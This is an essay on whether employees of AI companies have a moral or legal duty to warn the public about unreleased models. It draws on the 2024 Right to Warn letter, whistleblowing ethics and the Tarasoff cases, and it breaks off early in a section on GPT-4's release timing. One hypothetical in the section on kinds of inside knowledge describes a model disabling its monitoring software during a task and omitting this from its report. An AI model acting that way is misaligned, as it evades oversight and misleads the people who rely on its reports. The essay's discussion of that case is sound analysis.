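# Do employees who know about unreleased AI systems have a duty to warn the public?

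## What AI company employees know first, and the argument that they must speak

A duty to warn is a moral or legal obligation to tell people about a danger they face, or to tell someone who can protect them. Philosophers and courts have mostly discussed it for therapists, engineers and civil servants. The question now also arises at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because they train and test new models, and often use them internally, before releasing them. Insiders can therefore learn of a danger well before the people it may harm. Insiders here are current and former employees, contractors and invited testers who have seen a company's non-public models, results or incidents.

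In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing for the freedom to pass such knowledge on. Eleven were from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two were from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at these companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were then at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

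The signatories' main factual claim was that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work and how high the risks of various harms are. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold a company to account, they argued, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, without the organisation's permission, to someone able to act on it. The signatories expected little from the ordinary legal protections for it, because these focus on illegal acts and no law yet covered many of the risks they had in mind.

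They asked companies for four things. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by taking away money or shares an employee has already earned. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It should let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risk to the public after other routes have failed. They accepted that once a proper anonymous process exists, employees should try it before making such disclosures.

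The letter grew out of a dispute over exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, follows the story from his comment about this on the forum LessWrong to an investigation by the news site Vox and then to the letter, which he helped to organise. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, TIME reported. She also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, which according to AIWI had been open since April. The hotline met at most part of the signatories' request, which was for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body.

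The letter's four requests concern a right to speak. Each is about what companies should stop doing or start allowing, and the signatories never wrote that an employee who stays silent does wrong. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, distinguishes an option to release a secret, which makes releasing it permissible, from a duty to release it, which makes keeping it wrong. Still, the letter contains most of the material for an argument that insiders have the duty too. If the danger is as grave as the signatories believed, and so few people are in a position to know about it, saying only that they may speak seems too weak. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that intelligence officers who witness unjustified harm have a duty to reveal it, and that others can blame and even punish them if they don't.

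### Five kinds of inside knowledge

"Non-public information" covers things that differ a good deal in how strong they are as evidence and in how people could act on them.

Some of what employees know first is about the capabilities of unreleased models, which a company uses or tests internally but has not made available to the public. Suppose a tester watches such a model find an unknown flaw in a common web browser and write a working program to exploit it. The browser's developers could use a warning about the flaw the same day. This kind of knowledge tends not to stay exclusive for long, because once the company releases the model, or a rival trains one as good, other people can see the same thing.

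A model's behavior in safety tests is a separate matter from its ability, since a model of modest ability can still behave badly. Suppose a company gives its model the routine job of freeing space on a server, and in three runs out of a hundred the model switches off the software that monitors it and leaves this out of its report. Nobody without access to the model can repeat the test. But the result needs interpreting, because the instructions may have been ambiguous. The engineers may also correct the fault before release, and a tester who leaves the company before then won't know whether they did.

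Employees can be more certain about incidents, because these have already happened. If a thief copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, there are probably logs of it. The theft may endanger people outside the company who have no way of finding out about it. The 2024 letter did not list incidents among the things that companies know and the public doesn't.

Insiders also know how a model works, including its training data, the amount of computing used, and perhaps a new method that makes it much better at planning. An expert could learn something from these details about where the field is heading. For most warnings, though, the design is the least useful and most hazardous thing to reveal, because a training recipe would help a rival developer a lot and the public very little. The signatories' concession on trade secrets barely restricts would-be warners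 if they can describe the danger without the recipe.

Employees also know what their colleagues and leaders believe about the risk. Most of a safety team may think that the next model will be too dangerous to release on the planned date, and a director may have admitted as much in a meeting. Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for leaving OpenAI, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly in its attempt to build artificial general intelligence. Such beliefs are evidence, because the people who hold them have seen the test results and the incidents, but they are second-hand, and an outsider can't check a colleague's worry as she can check a log. People who share an office also influence one another. Bellaby, writing about spies, draws on psychological research which suggests that secretive groups lose their outside points of reference and come to treat harmful policies as normal.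 If AI laboratories are similar, calm inside a company is weak reassurance, though it doesn't follow that alarm there is reliable.

### The argument from knowledge to duty

The argument that insiders must speak has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Evidence: the insider has good evidence of a grave danger.
2. Exclusivity: the people at risk lack this evidence and cannot readily get it.
3. Usefulness: a warning would let someone reduce the danger.
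4. Cost: the cost of warning is not excessive.
5. So the insider must warn.

It resembles an older set of conditions by the business ethicist Richard De George. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) treats his work and Norman Bowie's as the standard account of whistleblowing. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a TU Delft course page for engineers, gives a version of De George's conditions with five parts. The organisation will do serious harm to the public. The would-be whistleblower has told her superior, who will do nothing effective. She has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as are reasonable given the danger and her own safety. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer. She also has good reason to think that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

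Two of De George's conditions require employees to raise the concern inside the organisation first, and the argument from knowledge is compatible with that. Under that argument, the insider must warn someone, but the right person may be a manager, a board member or a regulator. A duty to tell the public follows only if nobody closer will act, or if only the public can.

Another difference is that De George has no condition about exclusivity. He seems to assume that the whistleblower knows something the public does not. This was reasonable for the cases his generation of writers discussed. According to Minnesota State, Ford engineers found while designing the Pinto, a small car on sale from 1971, that its fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision, and the press obtained Ford's internal documents in 1977. The lead time, the interval between insiders learning something and the public being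 able to learn it, was at least six years. Few people outside Ford could have tested a car that did not yet exist. The assumption is much less safe in AI, because researchers publish a great deal and several companies build similar systems at about the same time.

The argument depends on its evidence premise because an insider without good evidence has only a worry, which she may have good reason to raise with colleagues but hardly owes to the public. Minnesota State sets a demanding standard for breaking a professional confidence. The harm must be major, and the threat must be credible, clear and so imminent that there is little time to look for another solution. Much of what worries AI researchers would not be imminent enough to meet that standard.

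The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects more generally that anyone who leaks state secrets has only partial information. The leaker doesn't know what constraints the decision-makers faced or what the leak will cause. The same is true of an AI tester who has seen one alarming result and none of the discussion that followed. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, answer that this objection would rule out every disclosure, since everyone who makes a choice under uncertainty has partial information. They ask instead that people not disclose anything they know to be false or lack adequate evidence for. That seems right, but the evidence they have in mind is of a crime or a gross violation of rights that has already happened. An insider who predicts that next year's model will be uncontrollable, however honest she is, has no document that would show whether she is right.

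An insider's knowledge is not exclusive if the people at risk already have it or could get it with a little effort. Her warning then adds little, and her obligation shrinks to that of any well-informed citizen. She may still have some duty to speak, because confirming what outsiders only suspect can change what they do about it. Knowledge shared by many insiders is still exclusive if it has not left the company. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, forbade departing staff to mention that the agreements existed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them, and the company appears to have used such terms since 2017, but the public did not hear of them until May 2024. Sharing a secret among many people does raise the separate problem of which of them must speak. Exclusivity also depends on the law. When the signatories complained of weak disclosure obligations, California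 had not yet passed its transparency act for advanced AI, which the governor signed in September 2025.

The argument applies only if a warning would help someone reduce the danger, for example by repairing the flaw, delaying the release, guarding the server or staying away. This is easy to overlook because alarming people feels like accomplishing something. A warning can also make matters worse, for instance by telling attackers that a certain kind of flaw exists before anyone has repaired it. Even when nobody can prevent the harm, there may be another reason to speak. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* mentions a view that disclosure is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy, and people who know of a danger can at least decide for themselves how to live with it. This reason supports a right to speak more readily than a duty.

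Real whistleblowers have most reason to care about the cost premise. Kokotajlo said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote at the time that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, and he was willing to lose the shares for it even though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. OpenAI later told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not.

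Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether such risks, which for some whistleblowers include prison, put the act beyond the call of duty. Bellaby argues that when the personal sacrifice is excessive, whistleblowers no longer have a duty to speak but still have a right to. He also quotes a stricter principle from De George, that we must prevent great harm to a great many people even at considerable sacrifice to ourselves. Applied to AI, this principle could demand almost any personal sacrifice, because some insiders think human extinction is possible. It is usable only if we discount the harm by how likely it is and by how likely a warning is to help, so the duty again depends on the evidence of harm and the usefulness of speaking.

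### Knowledge as the ground of a duty, or as its condition

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that employees must speak also requires a moral principle connecting knowledge to obligation. Philosophers disagree about what that principle is.

Suppose a woman walking along a road at dusk finds that a flood has carried away the bridge, and cars are coming. She did not build the bridge, does not work for the highway department, and has made no promises to anyone. Nearly everyone would agree that she ought to stand in the road and wave the drivers down.

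One explanation is that seeing the gap gave her a new duty. Her knowledge is then the ground of a special duty, which some people have and others lack because of their role, acts, promises or position. The alternative is that she already had the duty everyone has to prevent grave harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. Her knowledge is then only a condition that makes this general duty fall on her, much as being the only strong swimmer on a beach would when someone is drowning.

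Bellaby's theory is of the second sort. He starts from the "Good Samaritan" principle that people ought to help others in danger if doing so requires minimal sacrifice, and he treats whistleblowing as a way of defending others. An intelligence officer has special access to information, but when she uses it to defend others, she fulfils a duty that everyone shares.

Both explanations give the right answer about the woman at the bridge, but they give different answers in other cases. Suppose a highway crew has already put up barriers and flares. If knowledge is only a condition of the duty, she can go home, since nothing she does would prevent any further harm. If knowledge itself creates the duty, she arguably still owes the drivers something, even if only to check that they have noticed the barriers. An AI employee is in a similar position when an independent evaluator with access to the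 company's models has already reported the danger she found.

Or imagine that she hears timber cracking beyond the bend and turns back to avoid finding out what it was. If knowledge is the ground of the duty to warn, she never had that duty, and her critics have to blame her for something else. If knowledge is a condition, she had a general duty to prevent grave harm and failed in it, because a short walk would have told her what she needed to know. The same question applies to a manager who prefers not to open the test report.

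The choice also affects how much an insider must give up. Special duties usually demand more than general ones; we expect a lifeguard to attempt a rescue in rougher seas than we would expect of a bather. If inside knowledge creates a special duty, an AI researcher might have to sacrifice her career to fulfill it. If it only triggers a general duty, her job matters only for what it lets her learn. She then owes about as much as any stranger in her position would, and a university scientist who works out the same danger from published papers owes as much as she does.

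The general duty is enough to explain the bridge example, without a second duty that arises when someone looks. The argument for a special duty is stronger for people who gained their knowledge through a position of trust. But their duty seems to come from the trust, and the knowledge again only makes it possible to fulfil.

### Davis and the duty that comes from complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the duty has a different source. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that the standard theory has many exceptions when compared with what whistleblowers have actually done. Kline lists three. The paradox of burden is that the theory asks people to help when the burden on them is reasonable, while whistleblowers often suffer severely. The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal a wrong, such as a false record, that injures nobody in the ordinary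 sense. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they speak about.

Davis tested his alternative on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly recounts a teleconference on the night before the launch in January 1986. The firm's engineers tried to stop the launch, but its managers conferred privately and let it go ahead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven. Davis focuses on Boisjoly's later testimony before the presidential commission on the disaster. That testimony could not save the crew, so a duty that depends on preventing their deaths cannot explain it. One might answer that Boisjoly was protecting later crews, and Kline argues that Davis's exceptions rest on misunderstandings of the received view or misreadings of cases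 such as this one.

Davis argues that whistleblowers are obliged to speak because of their own part in the wrong. They are usually deep in the activity they reveal, he wrote in a passage quoted by Oxford University Press, and we should understand their obligation "to derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm." In a 2003 handbook chapter, summarised by CIO Wiki, he specified that an employee must speak out when she believes that her firm is doing serious wrong and that her work for it will contribute to that wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Jing notes in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that complicity, on this view, is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) applies the same idea to civil servants.

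Bellaby also uses the word "complicity", but for him an officer first has a duty to prevent harm and becomes complicit by failing to do so, whereas Davis puts the complicity first and treats speaking as the way out of it.

Davis's theory and the argument from knowledge assign the duty to speak to different people at an AI company. On Davis's theory, the clearest case is an engineer who trains a model that she believes her employer will release recklessly. A safety researcher may also have the duty if the company cites her work as reassurance while ignoring what she found. An invited tester who has seen the same results does not, because he has contributed nothing to the wrong. Nor does anyone who has resigned, since on Davis's account, as CIO Wiki summarises it, you cannot blow the whistle on a firm after you have left it. That would exclude eight of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter.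 One of the eight, Daniel Ziegler, left OpenAI in 2021 after helping to develop techniques that later went into ChatGPT, so the company was still using his work after he left. A defender of Davis could widen the theory to cover past contributions, and probably should.

The theory's implication about quiet resignation is harder to fix. An engineer who leaves and says nothing has stopped contributing, so under the theory her duty to warn ends the day she goes. But the people at risk know no more than they did before, and if she owed the duty to them, it is strange that resigning would end it.

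The woman at the bridge is a problem for Davis for a similar reason, because she ought to warn the drivers even though she is not complicit in anything. He can fairly reply that his theory is about whistleblowing, which happens inside organisations, and that warning drivers is something else. But he would then be conceding that a blameless witness may have a duty to warn, and an AI insider could be such a witness.

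Minnesota State discusses one such witness, Ronald Haeberle, the army photographer at My Lai, where American soldiers killed more than 500 Vietnamese civilians in March 1968. He left the army within two weeks and kept his photographs to himself until November 1969, after newspapers had broken the story. The textbook's argument for a duty is that he had overwhelming evidence and reason to think such killings were continuing, so publishing earlier might have saved lives. On this view, his duty was stronger than that of others who knew, because his evidence was the most powerful. The argument against is that he was not a professional, so he had no special duty to serve the public, and publishing earlier would have been more than anyone could demand of him.

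The second argument concludes too much. Haeberle's lack of a special duty shows only that he had no more of a duty than other people, and other people have a duty to prevent grave harm when they can do it at a bearable sacrifice. Whether he had to speak depends on what he would have sacrificed and whether speaking would have helped. Both are already premises of the argument from knowledge. The same is true for AI researchers, who have no licence or oath.

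Kline's main objection supports the same conclusion. He argues that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when this leads to lost jobs and damaged companies. If whistleblowing were mainly a way for employees to avoid complicity, the rest of us would have little reason to accept those losses. We protect whistleblowers because what they know can keep us safe. Complicity still matters, because it affects how much trouble a person should accept to give a warning. The builder who knew that the bridge was weak owes the drivers a warning for the same reason the passer-by does, but should accept much more trouble to deliver it.

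Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, whose work Jing discusses, instead base the duty on the organisation's own structure of roles. They see reporting a failure as part of doing one's job properly. This is plainly true of an internal investigator, and it would be true of someone an AI company employs to test its models. Jing objects that this works only where the organisation is already open and accountable. A tester's job description can oblige her to report to her manager, but it usually won't cover what she owes to people outside the company if the manager does nothing.

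### Four questions for a real case

On any of these accounts, whether an insider had a duty to speak depends on the facts of the episode as well as on moral theory. Four questions identify the relevant facts about knowledge.

An account of what insiders knew should separate what the system could do, how it behaved in tests, what incidents occurred, how it was designed, and what employees believed, because a log of a break-in is very different evidence from a colleague's forecast.

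Rival laboratories, outside evaluators and readers of published research may have known the same thing or been close to knowing it. If so, the insider's knowledge was less exclusive than it seemed from inside the company.

How much a warning can achieve depends partly on how long employees know about an AI system before the public does. If they know only two days earlier, a warning can achieve little unless the harm would occur within those two days.

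A warning about the flaw in the web browser would have been useful because its developers could have repaired it. It is much harder to say who should have acted on a prediction about a model that nobody has built yet, and what they should have done.

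## The Tarasoff ruling: when knowing of a danger creates a legal duty

The best-known legal duty to warn comes from a case about a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Tobriner (1976) set out the facts as the victim's parents alleged them, because the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether those allegations could support a lawsuit.

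In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Two psychiatrists agreed with Moore that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, decided that he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Harvey Powelson, the head of the psychiatry department, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered them not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on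 27 October, shortly after her return, he went to her home and killed her.

Four clinicians and several police officers knew about Poddar for roughly two months, but their knowledge was still exclusive in the sense that matters to someone in danger, because Tatiana had no way of learning it. The evidence was Poddar's own statement of what he meant to do. A warning would also have been easy to act on. Tatiana was abroad when Poddar made the threat, but Moore could have told her family, and her brother would presumably not have moved in with Poddar.

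### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

Tobriner had also written the court's first opinion in the case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974). He held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert a danger arising from a patient's condition is legally obliged to give it. As a second ground, he reasoned that people who have partly created a danger must warn of it, and that the failed attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous.

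The court reheard the case, and its 1976 opinion replaced the earlier one. The duty was now to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist could fulfil it by warning the victim or someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking other reasonable steps. This is more flexible than a duty to warn, but it can also be more demanding, because telling someone may not be enough. Moore had told the police, and the court still allowed the parents to pursue their claim. Justice Mosk, who agreed with that result on narrower grounds, doubted that the law should require more than Moore had done.

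### Why the therapists had a duty and the police did not

Tobriner began by saying that a legal duty is a conclusion judges reach, for reasons of policy, that someone should be liable for a certain kind of harm, rather than a fact they discover. The most important of those reasons is that the person could foresee the harm. People must normally take care not to endanger anyone whom their own conduct might foreseeably hurt.

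The therapists could foresee Tatiana's death, but they did not cause it in the ordinary sense, and the common law treats failing to help differently from doing harm. As a general rule, nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. The woman who finds the bridge washed away could legally go home without warning any drivers. In a footnote, Tobriner called this rule "morally questionable". He explained that it survives partly because it is hard to write a workable rule for cases where fifty people might all fail to attempt a rescue. Courts have limited the rule by recognising more and more exceptions for special relationships.

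Such a relationship can be with the person in danger or with the dangerous person. The therapists had none with Tatiana, but they had one with Poddar, who was their patient. California's earlier cases had involved defendants who had relationships with both people, but Tobriner argued that one was enough. Courts elsewhere had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. In a federal case, the Veterans Administration had placed a mental patient in a job on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The farmer let the patient come and go as he liked after work, and he borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The court held the agency liable even though the agency had no special relationship with the wife.

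The court's treatment of the police is the best evidence that knowledge alone did not create a duty to warn. As Mosk noted, Moore had told the police that Poddar was planning to kill a girl identifiable as Tatiana. Yet the court held that they had no duty to warn her because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. (A statute separately protected them from liability for letting Poddar go.) Tobriner said he did not need to decide whether foreseeing a harm could ever be enough by itself, since the therapists had the required relationship. But he dismissed the claim against the police because they lacked one, which leaves little room for a duty based on foresight alone.

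Philosophers dispute whether knowledge is the ground of a duty or only a condition of it, and the ruling fits the second view. Unlike Bellaby's general duty to help, though, the duty in *Tarasoff* falls only on people in certain relationships. A moral argument need not accept that restriction. Courts have good reason to be cautious because it is hard to decide which of fifty bystanders should pay damages, but that difficulty doesn't show that a bystander who could easily have saved someone did nothing wrong.

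### How certain a therapist must be

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Justice Clark's dissent cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but who were transferred to such hospitals after a Supreme Court decision. In the following year, only seven of them did or threatened anything serious enough to send them back.

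Tobriner replied that therapists need only show the skill normal in their profession, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the killing. He also argued that the evidence required depends on how it will be used. The same court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. Because a warning confines nobody, he thought weaker evidence was enough, and that the lives warnings might save justified some unnecessary ones. Mosk accepted this for a therapist who has actually predicted violence. He objected to making therapists liable for failing to predict violence they should have foreseen, which he said would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance."

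Tobriner's point about evidence is useful outside therapy. An AI tester who takes a disturbing result to a regulator, who can check it in private, needs less proof than one who tells the newspapers that her company's product is unsafe. She might be wrong in either case, but a mistaken public warning would do much more damage.

### Whether breaking confidence makes people less safe

Clark objected mainly that the new duty would cause more violence than it prevented. Dangerous people would avoid therapy if they knew a therapist might report them, and those who did come would keep their worst thoughts to themselves. Even patients who told their therapists everything would be harder to treat afterwards, because treatment depends on trust. Since therapists cannot tell which threats are serious, fear of lawsuits would lead them to warn too often or to confine people who would never have hurt anyone.

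The majority called the prediction speculative. Therapists had said in an earlier case that their work could not survive if courts made them disclose what patients told them, and it had survived. Since 1965 California's rules of evidence had also denied confidentiality to communications when disclosure was necessary to prevent a danger, so patients had never been promised complete secrecy. Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but he wanted therapists to report threats only when necessary to avert danger, and as discreetly as possible.

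Neither side had much evidence at the time about how patients would react. Other states later adopted versions of the duty at different times, which allowed the economist Griffin Edwards to compare homicide rates before and after. In *Doing Their Duty* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2014), he estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent.

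An earlier version of the study, a chapter of his dissertation, explains the method. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, classified each state in each year as having a mandatory duty, a discretionary rule that let therapists warn without requiring it, or neither. He matched this to homicide figures from death certificates for 1981 to 2003 and estimated an equation of the form

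log(h) = αm + βd + γX + s + y + e

In this equation, h is a state's homicide rate in a given year, while m and d are each 1 if the state had a mandatory or discretionary law that year and 0 if not. X stands for measured influences such as unemployment, police spending and the suicide rate. The term s covers lasting differences between states, y covers changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and e is what remains unexplained. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend over time. The coefficient α is roughly the proportional change in homicides associated with a mandatory law after these adjustments, and Edwards estimated it at about 0.05.

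Some of his checks support the result. The estimate rose by around seven percentage points when he used a separate set of police data and left out killings by strangers. We would expect this if the laws were responsible, because they apply when a patient threatens someone identifiable. The laws showed almost no relationship with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so he was probably not just picking up a general rise in crime.

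There are good reasons to be cautious about this figure. Edwards had no data on what happened in therapy, so he could not tell whether patients stayed away, patients said less or therapists turned risky people down. The effect is also surprisingly large. He cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share were similar, a 5 per cent rise in all homicides would mean that killings by this group had risen by half. Edwards answers that the group should also include people whom the laws kept out of treatment, but nobody knows how much bigger that would make it. Many states also adopted their laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was probably causing many killings in the cities, and he acknowledges that good measures of crack use are scarce. The estimate has also changed since the first working paper.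 *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post about that version, gave a figure nearly twice as high.

Edwards recommended that states make warnings optional or drop the duty. He found no significant effect of discretionary laws, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that they are safer than mandatory ones. If he is right about the mandatory laws, that is a reason to prefer a right to speak, which the AI employees asked for in 2024, over an enforceable duty. Just as a patient may stay silent with a therapist who has to warn others, a manager could well stop showing test results to staff who are legally obliged to report what they see. We can't estimate how often this would happen from a study of homicide and therapy.

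### A threat to nobody in particular

Four years after *Tarasoff*, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court considered a killer who had threatened no particular person. Richardson (1980) wrote for the 5–2 majority. The county had been holding a juvenile offender, James F., and knew that he was likely to attack young children. He had said that if released he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but not which one. The county let him go home to his mother on temporary leave without warning her, the police or the neighbours. Within a day he murdered the Thompsons' young son, who lived a few doors away.

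The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone. Richardson wrote that such a duty depends on a prior threat to a specific, identifiable victim, or to a group who can be effectively warned. California had 315,143 people on probation in 1977. If officials announced the release of every offender who had a violent history and had made a general threat, the public would hear so many warnings that each would mean little. Parents already told their children to beware of strangers, and an announcement would give them little else to do. Announcements would also stigmatise former prisoners and make it harder for them to return to normal life.

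Richardson quoted a calculation that shows why there would be so many false alarms. Suppose one person in a thousand will kill, and a test classifies 95 per cent of killers and 95 per cent of everyone else correctly. Among 100,000 people it would identify 95 of the 100 killers, but also 4,995 people who would never kill anyone. Fewer than one in fifty of the people identified would kill. The example came from a discussion of locking people up, as Tobriner pointed out in his dissent, but an official who publicised every positive result would frighten people with the same false alarms.

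Tobriner thought the majority had confused whether the county had a duty with how it should carry out that duty. A doctor must tell a patient if his medicine makes it unsafe for him to drive, even though nobody can name the pedestrians he might hit. If warning the whole neighbourhood was impractical, the county could have told James's mother, who might have watched him and kept him away from small children. The majority dismissed this as conjecture, but it seems plausible that a mother would do this after learning that her son intended to kill a child.

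The majority's reasons depend on warnings being frequent and vague, and on people already taking the precautions available to them. These conditions can all be absent even when a danger faces everyone. When a city finds dangerous bacteria in its water supply, it cannot say who will fall ill, but a general warning works well because the city rarely issues one and can tell people to take a specific new precaution, boiling their water. Whether anyone can name the victims is therefore only a rough guide to whether a warning will help.

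Richardson's objection is strong against general warnings from AI employees but weak against specific ones. A statement that a future model may be catastrophic resembles an announcement that a dangerous offender is somewhere in the state. It gives ordinary people nothing to act on, and they will pay less attention each time another employee repeats it. A report that an unreleased model can break into a widely used kind of server is much more like the report on the water, even though millions of people may be at risk.

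Richardson's argument also relied on a political decision. California's legislature knew that some released prisoners would commit new crimes and chose to keep its probation and parole programmes because of their benefits. Legislators who have never seen a company's test results have made no comparable decision about the danger those results reveal. A warning might help people by allowing their representatives to make that decision, even if no individual could protect herself.

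### Manufacturers and dangers that everyone knows

The law does require general warnings from manufacturers. A company that sells ladders cannot predict which customers will fall, but it must still warn of hidden dangers. Tobriner relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, for his special-relationship rule. Under the same *Restatement*, a seller must warn of a danger that it knows about or should know about with reasonable skill and foresight. It need not warn of obvious or generally known dangers, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife.

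The California Supreme Court had applied a similar rule outside product liability in *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), which Richardson discusses. A state agency had placed a boy with homicidal tendencies in a foster home without warning the foster mother about them, and he attacked her. The court held that anyone who creates a foreseeable peril "not readily discoverable by endangered persons" must warn them. The state therefore should have told her whatever its agents "knew or should have known" about the danger.

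This is the clearest legal statement that exclusive knowledge matters. A manufacturer has to consider what the people at risk know, even if rival companies or university researchers know more. If medical journals have linked a solvent to cancer, the company that sells it should know this, but most house painters probably do not. Publication then strengthens the case for a warning, because the company has no excuse for not knowing and the painters are still unaware of the danger. Similarly, a danger does not become generally known to the public when a few thousand machine-learning researchers read a paper about it.

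Because the duty also covers dangers a manufacturer "should have known" about, a manufacturer cannot escape it by refusing to run an obvious test or leaving the results unread. However, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits can still discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society depends on them to do so. A court can hold a company to the tests that experts already consider standard, but it is harder to blame the company for not inventing a test that would have revealed a new kind of danger. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

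Product liability mainly governs products that a company supplies to others, which leaves an important gap for unreleased models. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment, a company's use of its unreleased model for its own work, among the limits on the scope of product liability. An outsider harmed by such a model would probably have to rely on general negligence law.

### What carries over to AI employees

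The company that sells a product has the duty to warn customers, and an engineer does not take on that duty merely by learning of a defect. To have a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, she would need a special relationship with the people in danger or with whoever endangers them.

Employees of AI companies usually have no such relationship with the public. They do have one with the company, but they lack the authority a therapist has over a patient. A therapist examines and treats the patient and can recommend confinement, so it makes sense to hold him partly responsible for what the patient does. An employee takes instructions from her employer and can be dismissed by it. The campus police had more power over Poddar than most employees have over a company, and they still had no duty to warn.

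A court would have to extend the rule in *Tarasoff* considerably to cover a safety tester's relationship with the model she tests, because the rule is about relationships with other people and a model is not a person in law. Her role may still seem similar to a therapist's, with the model as the patient, since she examines it, forms a professional opinion about what it may do and can recommend that the company keep it away from the internet.

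Employees who helped to build a dangerous model might have a duty on another basis. In discussing the police, Tobriner considered a rule that anyone who realises he has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The rule resembles Davis's view that people must speak because of their part in a wrong, but it applies even if creating the risk was not wrong. Tobriner found no facts that would bring the police under the rule and said that applying it to them would raise difficult problems of causation. Those problems would be worse at an AI company, where hundreds of people may have contributed to a model and none of them could have released it alone.

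The law therefore gives most AI employees no general duty to warn the public, though they may still have a moral one. The law-review article *Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat* argues that mental health professionals should have a duty to treat a dangerous patient, but no duty to warn the victim or call the police unless anyone else in the same position would be equally liable for failing to do so. Unlike treatment, which requires a clinician, a warning can come from anyone who knows about the threat. By the same reasoning, a safety engineer would have a special duty to fix the model or refuse to approve it, but any moral duty to warn would be one she shares with everyone else.

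*Tarasoff* left open whether a superior's order can release an employee from a duty to people in danger. The therapists were employees of the university, and Moore argued that he had to obey Powelson once Powelson had overruled him. Tatiana's parents replied that Moore's duty to people in danger came before his duty to his superior. The court did not decide who was right, because the complaint did not say when Powelson gave the order, exactly what he ordered, or whether he had the authority to overrule Moore about Moore's own patient.

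## GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview: how long a new model stays unknown

Courts have asked whether the people at risk could readily discover a danger. We can estimate how long they could not readily discover an AI model's dangers, because companies sometimes publish when they finished training a model or began using it. The dates are unusually good for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026.

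### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the language model it later put into its chatbot ChatGPT, in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model. That month the company began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and law. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model. It announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to software developer Simon Willison's blog. That was about seven months after training ended (between 195 and 225 days, since OpenAI named only the month).

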